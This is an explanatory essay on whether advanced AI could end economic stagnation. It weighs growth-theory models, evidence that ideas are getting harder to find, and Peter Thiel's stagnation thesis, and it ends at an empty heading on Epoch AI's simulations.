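# Whether advanced AI could end economic stagnation and lift the material limits on human life

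## The argument and its terms

Economic stagnation is a long period in which living standards rise slowly or not at all. Some technologists, economists and philosophers think advanced AI is the best available way to end it. In their view, machines that could do most human mental work would speed up science and production enough to free people from much disease, toil and scarcity. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, Wynne and Derr describe the most hopeful scenario, in which machines can produce everything and scarcity, the basic problem of economics, disappears. They see little evidence for that outcome today. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimates that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, thinks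 people might not notice a gain that small.

### Measuring income and technology

GDP per person is the usual measure of material living standards. Statisticians add up the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjust for inflation and divide by the population. The Washington Examiner puts the US figure at about $87,000, and Wynne and Derr put its growth since 1870 at about 1.9 percent a year. Because it is an average, it can rise while many people's incomes do not. It also misses things that people value. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) point out in *Machines of mind* that statisticians sometimes assume the output of mental work is proportional to the labour that goes into it. Under that assumption, measured output does not rise when an economist writes twice as many useful analyses in the same hours.

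Over generations, GDP per person rises because productivity does. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it can rise for two reasons. One is capital deepening, which means that workers get more equipment, as when a second oven lets a baker bake more bread in an hour. The other is that workers produce more with the same equipment in the same hours, as when a bakery finds a better recipe. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures this second kind of gain. RAND, a research organisation, describes TFP as the residual, the growth that remains after accounting for hours and capital.

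Nobody observes TFP directly, so economists work it out by subtraction. Suppose a country's output grows 3 percent in a year, its capital stock 3 percent and its hours worked 1 percent. Give labour a weight of 0.7 in production and capital 0.3, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, do in one of their models. Then:

TFP growth = 3 − (0.3 × 3) − (0.7 × 1) = 1.4 percent

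Total factor productivity (TFP) is the usual measure of technological progress, but it is rough because anything statisticians fail to count distorts it. Syverson (2026) describes firms paying staff to reorganise their work around AI. The wages count as a cost, but the better organisation does not count as output, so productivity at first looks lower than it is. Later, when the uncounted improvement starts to raise output, productivity growth is overstated.

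### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky gave a similar definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. This is a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than they did with the Black Death, the two world wars or the later waves of invention called the second and third industrial revolutions.

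Other writers define transformative AI differently. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) use the term in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* to mean AI that increases total factor productivity (TFP) growth by at least three to five times its historical average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, defines it as AI that enables machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

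If transformative AI means AI that multiplies growth, then it speeds up growth by definition. Only a definition based on what the AI can do leaves open whether it would speed up growth. Much of the disagreement between AI developers and economists is about whether those abilities would lead to faster growth.

Explosive growth means growth about ten times as fast as today's. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold at 30 percent annual growth in world output. At that rate, output would double in under three years, compared with roughly 23 years at the present rate of about 3 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu add the condition that output must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Without this condition, recovery from a disaster could count as explosive growth. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and rebuilding raised it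 to 90 a year later, output would have grown by 50 percent, but the world would still be poorer than before the war.

In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the fast growth also has to last at least a decade. Clancy calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth per person would equal about 90 years of progress at the familiar 2 percent, as much progress as separated covered wagons from rocket ships. Individual countries, including China and South Korea, have achieved double-digit growth, but they were catching up with richer countries. Davidson calls 30 percent growth for the whole world unprecedented.

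### A higher level of income, or faster growth

A new technology can make people richer once, after which growth continues at its old rate, or it can cause a lasting rise in the growth rate. Economists call the first a level effect and the second a growth effect.

Baily and colleagues give an example of each. Suppose AI makes mental workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two, and mental work makes up 60 percent of the economy. Output then ends up 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent higher than it would have been and stays there, which is a level effect. Suppose instead that the people behind innovation become 20 percent more productive and so raise productivity growth from 2 to 2.4 percent a year. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a given year. The faster growth would take about 42 years to add the same 18 percent, but the gain would keep widening after that.

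To end stagnation rather than interrupt it, AI would have to raise the long-run growth rate, not just the level of GDP. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects mainly a level effect. GDP is 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would be without AI, and people stay slightly richer, but growth returns almost to its old trend once firms have finished adopting the tools.

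Growth rates are hard to judge by eye because they compound. Income after *t* years at a yearly growth rate *g* is today's income multiplied by (1 + *g*) to the power *t*. Starting from $87,000 a head, that gives:

| Growth per year | Income doubles in about | Times as rich after 15 years | GDP per person after 15 years | Times as rich after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | $117,000 | 1.8 |
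| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 | $173,000 | 4 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 | $871,000 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | $4.5 million | 2,620 |

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into a growth rate. They suspect that most people would arrive at much lower rates this way, since being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot but takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. They also note that growth would not rise immediately, and a slow start means later growth must be faster to reach the same income. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 would take 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and multiplying it by ten would take 24.7 percent.

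### Three kinds of material limit

A growth rate does not show which hardships would end. To work that out, it helps to ask why people lack a particular good. Broadly, either nobody knows how to provide it, there are too few people to provide it, or it depends on something in nature that is in short supply.

A patient with an incurable disease is limited by a lack of knowledge, because no one has found a cure and spending more on existing treatments will not produce one. Once someone discovers a cure, everyone can use the knowledge. Besiroglu, following the economist Paul Romer, stresses that one person's use of an idea, such as the chain rule in calculus, leaves no less of it for others.

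Labour cannot be reused, so an hour that a carer spends with one person is not available for the next, and the same need returns tomorrow. A country may know how to look after its old people or build houses and still have too few carers and builders. Baily and colleagues observe that the scarcity of human labour has held back growth throughout history but has also kept up wages, because a wage is the market price of something scarce. Machines that ended the scarcity could remove both the limit on growth and the support for wages.

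Natural limits include the supply of energy and land. Erdil and Besiroglu count both among the inputs that an economy cannot increase quickly, and *The Economics of p(doom)* lists energy supply, the electric grid and computer cooling among the physical constraints on AI. Better knowledge can get more use out of a natural resource without increasing its supply. A taller building, for example, fits more homes on the same plot.

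Real shortages tend to combine limits on technology, labor and natural resources. A city without enough homes may lack cheap construction methods, builders and land. It may also lack permission to build, which is a legal and political limit rather than a material one.

### The argument in six premises

The case for AI as a cure for stagnation and scarcity runs as follows.

1. Progress has slowed. Rich countries are in technological stagnation, meaning a lasting slowdown in the rate at which new knowledge and technology raise living standards, a thesis that the investor Peter Thiel has defended for years. Matt Clancy, an economist, gives one ground for doubt, that US growth has been remarkably stable at around 2 percent a year for more than a century, and Syverson another, that US labour productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s.

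2. It slowed because new ideas, and the people who find them, are scarce. Research productivity is the growth in knowledge or technology obtained per unit of research effort, and by an estimate that *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites, it may be halving about every 13 years. Countries then need ever more researchers just to keep growth steady. Thiel himself doubts this diagnosis: in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he blames a society that became frightened of where science was going and regulated it too heavily.

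3. AI can supply that labour in growing quantity. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, whereas AI is an accumulable input, one that an economy can increase by investing part of its output, in this case in computers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe the version they asked fellow economists to assume: millions of systems at least as capable as the brightest human minds in virtually every field of thought, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Acemoglu is sceptical of any long-range forecast of what AI will do for research productivity, and, as *Making AI Inevitable* notes, he limited his own analysis to ten years.

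4. Discovery and output would then accelerate. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas; several standard growth models give the same result if machines can replace human labour well enough. Moll and Imas, who expect an explosion in what AI can do, doubt that double-digit growth would follow within 10 to 15 years, and the economist Ben Jones argues that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold innovation back even if intelligence were unlimited.

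5. The gains would reach ordinary life. The extra output would have to turn into medicine, housing, care and free time for people who now live mainly on their wages. Among the doubters are Pascual Restrepo, an economist whose model has the labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) falling towards zero, and again Thiel, who thinks a few companies may capture much of the return.

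6. The gains are worth the risks. Next to their world without scarcity, Wynne and Derr set another in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the outcome is human extinction, so a supporter of the argument has to hold that the expected benefits outweigh dangers on that scale. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose work *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises, give a reason for hesitation: when harms are uncertain and those who adopt a technology do not bear them in full, society may do best to adopt it gradually.

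A reader can accept some of these premises without the others. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth needs only that AI can replace human labour and that output would accelerate as a result. It would be just as strong if growth had never slowed. The slowdown and its cause matter for the further claim that AI is the best cure, because the best cure depends on the cause. Someone who blames regulation will want to change the rules first. Thiel does want lighter regulation of medicines and nuclear power, but he still supports AI because he thinks a society with no other source of growth would be mad to turn it down.

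## Whether technological progress in rich countries has stagnated, and why

Writers use the word stagnation for several problems. The first premise of the argument concerns technological stagnation, in which technological progress slows. Secular stagnation is a shortage of demand. Households and firms want to save more than anyone wants to invest, even when interest rates are low, so workers and factories stand idle. Cultural stagnation is a loss of ambition and originality. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat calls it decadence, by which he means that rich societies recycle old ideas, have few children and get little done through politics.

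A country can suffer from all of these at once, but identifying each one takes different evidence. An economy short of demand has spare capacity and could grow for several years without new inventions. In technological stagnation, growth is slow even when workers and machines are busy, because total factor productivity (TFP) is rising slowly. The two are hard to separate in practice because TFP also drops in a slump, when firms keep staff and machines they are not fully using.

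### The evidence for a slowdown

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, has argued since 2011 that most technology has progressed slowly since about 1970. He told The Harvard Salient in 2026 that in 1967 the word "technology" also meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and the Green Revolution in farming, whereas now it usually means computers. Ships, trains, cars and aircraft made travel ever faster until the Concorde, which left service in 2003. Life expectancy is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the 20th century. In 2024, a Hoover Institution interviewer quoted him as describing what remains as a "narrow cone of progress" around computers.

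These tests are selective, since an airline can also improve by becoming cheaper or safer. Economists prefer TFP because it covers the whole economy, and two of them, Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, have reached conclusions close to Thiel's. According to *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, Cowen thinks America has eaten the "low-hanging fruit" but will eventually recover, while Gordon foresees the end of growth. Gordon regards the strong productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 as a blip and expects, at best, a return to the slower pace of 1973 to 1996.

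The TFP figures support a slowdown, though not a continuous one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the American Economic Review in 2020) puts average US TFP growth at about 1.5 percent a year. Its data imply that TFP grew a little over half as fast in 2000–2014 as in the 1930s, but about as fast in the 2000s as in the 1980s, with a rebound in between. That pattern fits a drop at some point before the 1980s better than a steady decline.

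### The two percent record

GDP per person shows much less of a slowdown. Chad Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, puts its US growth at 2.0 percent a year since about 1880 in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). His earlier survey, *The Facts of Economic Growth*, gives 1.76 percent for 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent for 1929 to 2007, which on its own would suggest a slight acceleration. But growth was rapid from 1950 to 1973 and slower afterwards. On these figures, US growth returned to roughly its normal rate after an unusually fast quarter-century.

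This evidence also comes from the United States, while the premise is about all rich countries. Lange and Schmelzer (2025), in *Beyond Growth*, describe a prolonged slowdown in Europe and doubt that governments could raise growth there by much.

A steady average growth rate can hide a change in where growth comes from. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses a model in which growth in the very long run depends on having ever more people to look for ideas. Yet Jones calculates that population growth supplied only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a better match between people's talents and their jobs, and a rising share of people worldwide doing research. None of these can continue forever. The share of young people who go to university, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent. Jones therefore calls these sources of growth inherently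 temporary in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023). If he is right, two percent growth partly reflects one-time gains, and it could slow markedly once they run out.

Official figures may err in the other direction and miss real progress. When a new phone costs the same as the old one but takes better pictures, statisticians have to estimate what the improvement is worth, and if they guess too low, they record too little growth. A free map app barely counts toward GDP. These omissions can explain the slowdown only if they have grown. If statisticians missed half a percentage point of growth a year in the 1960s and miss the same amount now, true growth was higher than reported in both periods but fell just as much. Thiel suspects that people who appeal to unmeasurable benefits secretly agree with him that the measurable ones are disappointing. Even if they do, the uncounted benefits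 could still be large.

A weaker version of the first premise is therefore true. Productivity grows more slowly than it did in the mid-20th century, but American living standards have kept rising.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The second premise blames the slowdown on a scarcity of ideas and of people to find them. Bloom and colleagues supply its main evidence. They start from a simple accounting rule, a version of the equation for producing ideas in growth theory:

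growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate of something, such as crop yields, by the research effort behind it. They measure research effort as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the pay of a highly educated worker. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when such a worker earns $100,000 counts as 100 "effective researchers", even if part of the money bought microscopes. If research productivity were constant, doubling the number of effective researchers would double the growth rate.

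Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth, about 35 percent a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the research effort of the main chip firms and equipment makers rose 18-fold. Each effective researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a fall in research productivity of 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Productivity fell by a factor of 8 on their most conservative measure, and by a factor of 347 when only Intel's research is counted.

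For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The table gives some of their estimates.

| What researchers improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
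| Soybean yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −7.3% and −4.4% | 9 and 16 |
| Cotton yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 21, and no fall |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Deaths from heart disease, with clinical trials as the research measure | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

Studies of individual fields matter because the economy-wide total could mislead. If inventors keep opening up new fields, total research may grow while the number of researchers in each field, and what each of them achieves, stays the same. Bloom and colleagues studied individual fields and found that what each researcher achieves had declined in nearly all of them, except on one measure of cotton. Their company data are weaker evidence, because they cover only listed firms that report research spending, and sales can grow for reasons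 other than new ideas.

Research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. Jones calls this the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly, but because chips have also improved quickly, they are not the field where ideas are running out fastest. Research productivity fell by about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent of progress in chip density, compared with more than 3 percent for each 1 percent of progress in total factor productivity.

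### What the finding means

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage, so ideas can become "harder" to find even when researchers add as much to output as before. If a team adds 2 units to output every year, growth is 2 percent when output is 100 units but 1 percent when it reaches 200, and by this measure the team's research productivity has halved. In its *Should-Read* note on the study, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Their benchmark is the right one for an argument about growth rates, but a fall in research productivity by this measure does not show that scientists have become less inventive.

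The growing difficulty of finding ideas also can't explain the slowdown by itself. Research productivity was already falling in the decades when growth was fast, but the number of researchers rose enough to make up for it. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that growth depends on the balance between how hard ideas are to find and how good people have become at finding them. Growth has tended to speed up over most of history, so people's ability to find ideas must have improved faster than ideas became harder to find. This balance explains part, but not all, of the slowdown of the last 50 years.

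Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by counting ideas instead of inferring them from growth. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Firms now obtain more patents for each dollar of research, and firms whose patents grow faster still have faster growth in labour productivity. But the growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined.

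To check whether firms were simply patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents. The wording of these patents differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, and that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen.

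Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. A patent count measures how many inventions firms claim, so it can rise just because lawyers file more applications. Bloom and colleagues measure how much growth follows from research, which can fall even when the research succeeds if good inventions go unused. For example, yields stagnate if plant breeders develop a better seed but farmers are slow to buy it.

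Asterisk attributes the gap to markets, citing evidence that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists other possible causes, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth (which leads to fewer start-ups), and lobbying by large companies. Nobody has yet established how much each contributes.

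### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Even if research productivity stopped falling, the supply of researchers might shrink. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to stay constant. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) cites 2019 United Nations figures of 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Growth models usually assume a constant or rising population, and Jones asks what happens in them if the population falls permanently.

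In what he calls the Empty Planet result, living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. In the simplest model, where ideas do not get harder to find, income per person ends up at exp(*g*/*n*) times its present level, where *g* is today's growth rate and *n* is the rate at which the population declines. If both are 1 percent a year, income levels off at about 2.7 times what it is now. If ideas also get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimate, it levels off only 60 to 90 percent above today's level. Income stops growing because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. In these models, a constant population keeps finding ideas forever, though ever more slowly.

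This forecast covers the next century or two, and it cannot explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s, when research effort was growing fast. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of comments on Jones's paper, the economist Sam Kortum (2022) writes that he is not sure he cares if the last million people on Earth are only 2.7 times richer than people today. Jones also points to untapped talent. Until recently, China and India were too poor to train most of their potential scientists, and barriers kept many women from becoming inventors.

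### Thiel's diagnosis and his critics

Thiel distinguishes a "nature" explanation, in which the easy discoveries are gone, from a "nurture" explanation, in which people became risk-averse and regulated science heavily. He thinks both have some force but favours the second, which he considers more optimistic, presumably because people can change their rules. He says universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average scientist achieves 99 percent less, an argument much like that of Bloom and colleagues. He blames how science is run, saying that peer review favours conventional projects over eccentric ones and that only about 2 percent of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, go to scientists under 40.

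His other examples come from investing. He says he has found a fair number of good ideas in nuclear power and biotechnology, but that the hard part is getting them past regulators. A reactor that could take two years to build takes 15. He suspects that US nuclear regulation is really meant to stop the spread of weapons, and dates the change of attitude to 1974, when India tested a bomb after getting reactor technology from Canada and the United States. He offers this as his own alternative history, and gives little evidence for it beyond the timing.

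The journalist Jeet Heer accepts that growth slowed in the 1970s but finds Thiel's cultural explanation absurd. In a New York Times interview with Douthat in June 2025, Thiel said that progress stopped when "the hippies won", around the time of Woodstock in 1969. Heer (2025) replies in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* that Richard Nixon won, and after him Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who cut taxes and regulation without ending the stagnation. Heer prefers the account of left-wing historians such as Robert Brenner, who trace a "long downturn" to falling profits and weaker investment in new technology. His objection is strong against a general call for deregulation but weaker against Thiel's narrower complaint, because Reagan and Thatcher left drug trials and reactor licensing largely in place.

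*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) disputes that progress has slowed. It argues that most inventions combine existing parts, as the smartphone combined the telephone, the microprocessor and satellite navigation, so small advances can build up for decades before they change an economy. The essay also rejects Thiel's contrast between progress in computing and stagnation in the physical world, since software now helps to design drugs and run farms. It agrees with him that cautious institutions hold back the use of new technology. But if computing had transformed physical industries as much as the essay suggests, the figures should already show faster TFP growth.

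### What AI could do about each cause

If ideas are getting harder to find, adding AI researchers could compensate, but a one-time increase in their number would help only temporarily. With research productivity halving every 13 years, a tenfold increase in research effort would offset about 43 years of decline at today's growth rate. After that, growth would slow again unless the number of AI researchers kept rising or each one kept improving. Faster growth would also use up the easier ideas sooner.

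AI would address the problem of a shrinking population even more directly, because people can build more computers even when they have fewer children. It would do the work of the missing inventors, but companies would still have fewer customers and so less reason to invent.

AI is less suited to overcoming regulation and risk aversion. It could prepare an application for a new medicine or reactor and predict which designs are likely to pass, but it cannot grant approval. If approval holds a field back, more inventions mainly lengthen the queue. If Thiel is right that governments restrict reactors because they fear nuclear weapons, even a much safer design would not remove the objection. More inventions would also do little if good ideas already exist but fail to spread, as the Economic Innovation Group warns. AI might help weaker firms copy the leaders, or it might favour the firms that already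 have the most data and computing power.

When demand is weak, AI helps at first because companies have to spend money building data centres and power stations. Later, it could either strengthen or weaken demand. Better machines increase what an economy can produce, which does not help when firms already cannot sell all they could make. And if income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, who tend to save more of it, demand could weaken further.

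If the slowdown is only a measurement error, there is no stagnation for AI to end. In that case, people are already better off than the figures suggest, and statisticians could miss some of the benefits of AI in the same way.

AI is thus not especially well suited to solving the problem that Thiel mainly blames for stagnation, and his own expectations of it are restrained. According to *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025), his view in the Times interview was that only digital technologies, including AI, have made substantial progress. Thiel told Douthat that without AI there would be only stagnation, but he expected it to fall short of completely transforming society. In the Hoover interview, recorded in October 2024, he had compared AI to the internet in the late 1990s. The internet's arrival coincided with the productivity revival of 1996 to 2004, which faded within a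 decade.

Jones raises the possibility that AI will be the next great invention but will only keep US growth at about 2 percent for a while longer. That would disappoint Thiel even if AI turned out to be more important than the internet. Electricity, engines and semiconductors all transformed the economy while growth stayed at about 2 percent, and it may have slowed without them. Jones calls this the pessimistic view. He himself thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

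## How AI that does human work could speed up growth

Electricity, engines and semiconductors made workers far more productive, but people still had to do the rest of the work, and a country cannot manufacture more people. The theoretical case for much faster growth is that if machines can do human work, in laboratories as well as in factories and offices, an economy can expand its workforce by using its output to build more machines.

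### Why adding machines is not enough today

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common version is:

output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

The caret means "to the power of", and the exponents are the weights that the first section used to calculate TFP. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Davidson explains that this is reasonable because a country could build a copy of every factory, staff it with the same kind of workers and make twice as much of everything.

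Now suppose the number of workers stays fixed. Doubling capital multiplies output by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and doubling output takes about ten times as much capital. A bakery may benefit from a second oven, but a tenth would sit unused because nobody is free to load it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Ten times as many machines also cost ten times as much to replace when they wear out. If the country saves a fixed share of its income, it eventually spends all its savings on replacing machines, and the number of machines stops growing. After that, income per person rises only when technology improves.

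Diminishing returns set in because labour is fixed, so they disappear if machines can do the workers' jobs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, begin with the extreme case in which a machine is a perfect substitute for a person:

output = a × machines + b × workers

In this formula, the millionth machine adds as much to output as the first. Trammell and Korinek interpret *a* as the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *a* is 0.5, the economy reinvests 30 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 percent a year, even without new inventions, and output soon grows almost as fast. If inventors also keep raising *a*, the growth rate rises every year.

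Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, production needs both inputs, and adding more of only one brings smaller and smaller gains. Estimates for capital and labour today are at or below one. AI would remove this limit on growth if it raised the elasticity above one across the economy, even if it were not a perfect substitute for human workers. Trammell and Korinek think this will probably happen at some point even without a sudden advance in AI, because rising wages will eventually make it profitable to use machines that are now too expensive.

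How fast the economy grows depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu list a rapid increase in the number of AI workers as one of three drivers of explosive growth. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and they price that much computing at about $15,000. If an AI worker costs that much and does the work of an average American, their model gives growth above 30 percent a year as long as the economy invests at least 20 percent of its output, which is close to the historical saving rate in Western countries. Delays of a few years in putting the investment to use lower the growth rate only slightly.

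That result assumes that software will use computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and it leaves out the cost of the robot body that an AI plumber or nurse would need. Changes to either could alter the result considerably. At $150,000 per AI worker, the economy would have to invest everything it produces, by the same formula.

### The equation for new ideas

So far technology has either stood still or improved for reasons outside the model. To explain where improvements come from, growth theorists use an equation that Chad Jones introduced in 1995:

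new ideas = constant × research effort^λ × existing ideas^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas, because some of them work on the same discovery. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, doubling the stock of ideas doubles the flow of new ones, so a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. If φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. If φ is negative, they also find fewer new ideas each year.

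Dividing both sides by existing ideas gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = constant × research effort^λ ÷ existing ideas^(1 − φ)

For growth to stay steady, the quantities above and below the division sign must grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, the upper one grows at λ × *n*, and the lower one grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting them equal gives:

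steady growth of ideas = *n* × λ ÷ (1 − φ)

The fraction λ ÷ (1 − φ) is the long-run return to research. For the US economy as a whole, it is about one-third, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year. If researcher growth falls to 1 percent, technology growth eventually falls to a third of a percent, and if the number of researchers stops growing, technological progress slows towards zero.

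Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth, because research drives progress within the model, but the long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Davidson gives it about a 75 percent chance of being the right explanation of growth since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu also think it fits the record fairly well, though they give some weight to theories in which growth depends on institutions such as property rights. If those theories are right, adding researchers, human or artificial, would matter less.

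### When research effort can be bought

If AI can do research, a country can buy research effort. This can start the loop Davidson describes, in which new ideas raise output, the added output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. The loop speeds up growth only if research effort expands faster than ideas get harder to find.

A numerical example shows how narrow the margin is between growth speeding up and slowing down. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the return is the estimated one-third, and each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to one-eighth unless research effort rises eightfold. The example assumes that the first doubling takes 40 years in every case, or about 1.7 percent growth a year, and that the stock of machines grows as fast as output.

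| Who does the work | Research effort each time technology doubles | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of human researchers | unchanged | 320 years | 2,560 years |
| Human researchers whose number grows 5.3% a year | × 8 | 40 years | 40 years |
| AI does research, people do everything else | × 2 | 160 years | 640 years |
| AI does research and much of production | × 16 | 20 years | 10 years |

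When people still do everything except research, the supply of workers limits output, so doubling technology only doubles output. That funds twice as many AI researchers, but eight times as many are needed to keep growth steady. In the last row, machines do enough of the production that output equals technology × machines^0.75. Doubling technology then raises output, which funds more machines, which raise output again, until there are 16 times as many machines producing 16 times as much. Research effort also rises 16-fold, and growth doubles.

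The doublings in that row take 40, 20, 10 and 5 years, and so on, which adds up to 80 years. In theory, technology becomes infinite in year 80. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu identify increasing returns to accumulable inputs as one driver of explosive growth. This means that doubling both machines and technology more than doubles output. They show that growth becomes hyperbolic when the exponent on machines plus the return to research exceeds one. If the return to research is 0.32, the exponent on machines has to exceed 0.68. It is about 0.3 today, so AI would have to more than double the role of machines in production.

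Davidson found that letting machines replace labour produces explosive growth even in many models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century. He also found that steady growth in such models usually requires some parameter to have exactly the right value. With a slightly different value, growth either dies away or takes off. In the table, for example, steady growth requires the number of human researchers to grow by just the right amount. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century, and is less confident than most forecasters that growth will continue at 2 percent.

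### Automating research without automating production

Many hopes for AI concern science rather than factory work, so it matters which of these AI automates. Trammell and Korinek analyse the two separately and find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Even when they allow for land and other natural resources, whose owners receive less than 5 percent of income, the steady growth rate increases more than tenfold.

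If AI automates only research, the lasting gain in growth is small. With a return to research of one-third, long-run technological growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year. If the population is constant, growth still fades. Taken at face value, this result is a serious problem for the idea that AI scientists alone would end stagnation.

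There could still be a long burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. During the burst, the virtual researchers might also invent the machines that automate production, in which case growth would not have to fade.

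The return to research may also be higher for AI than for people. The average ability of researchers has probably fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research, whereas a company can copy its best AI any number of times. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that adjusts for this decline and raises the return from one-third to three-fifths. The return is also much higher in some fields than in the economy on average. Chip density, for example, grew about five times as fast as research effort on chips, which gives a return of about 5. For AI software, they infer a return above one. Where the return exceeds one, automated research can accelerate even if people still do all other work. The figure for chips, however, attributes all the progress to the industry's own research, leaving out the contribution of discoveries made elsewhere.

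Other theories of growth are less favourable. Some research may have to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last, and then a million extra researchers would add little. Faster invention could also weaken the incentive to fund research. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until someone produces a better one. If better ones arrived every few weeks, few companies would invest. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partly automating research reduces growth for this reason.

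### Epoch AI's simulations

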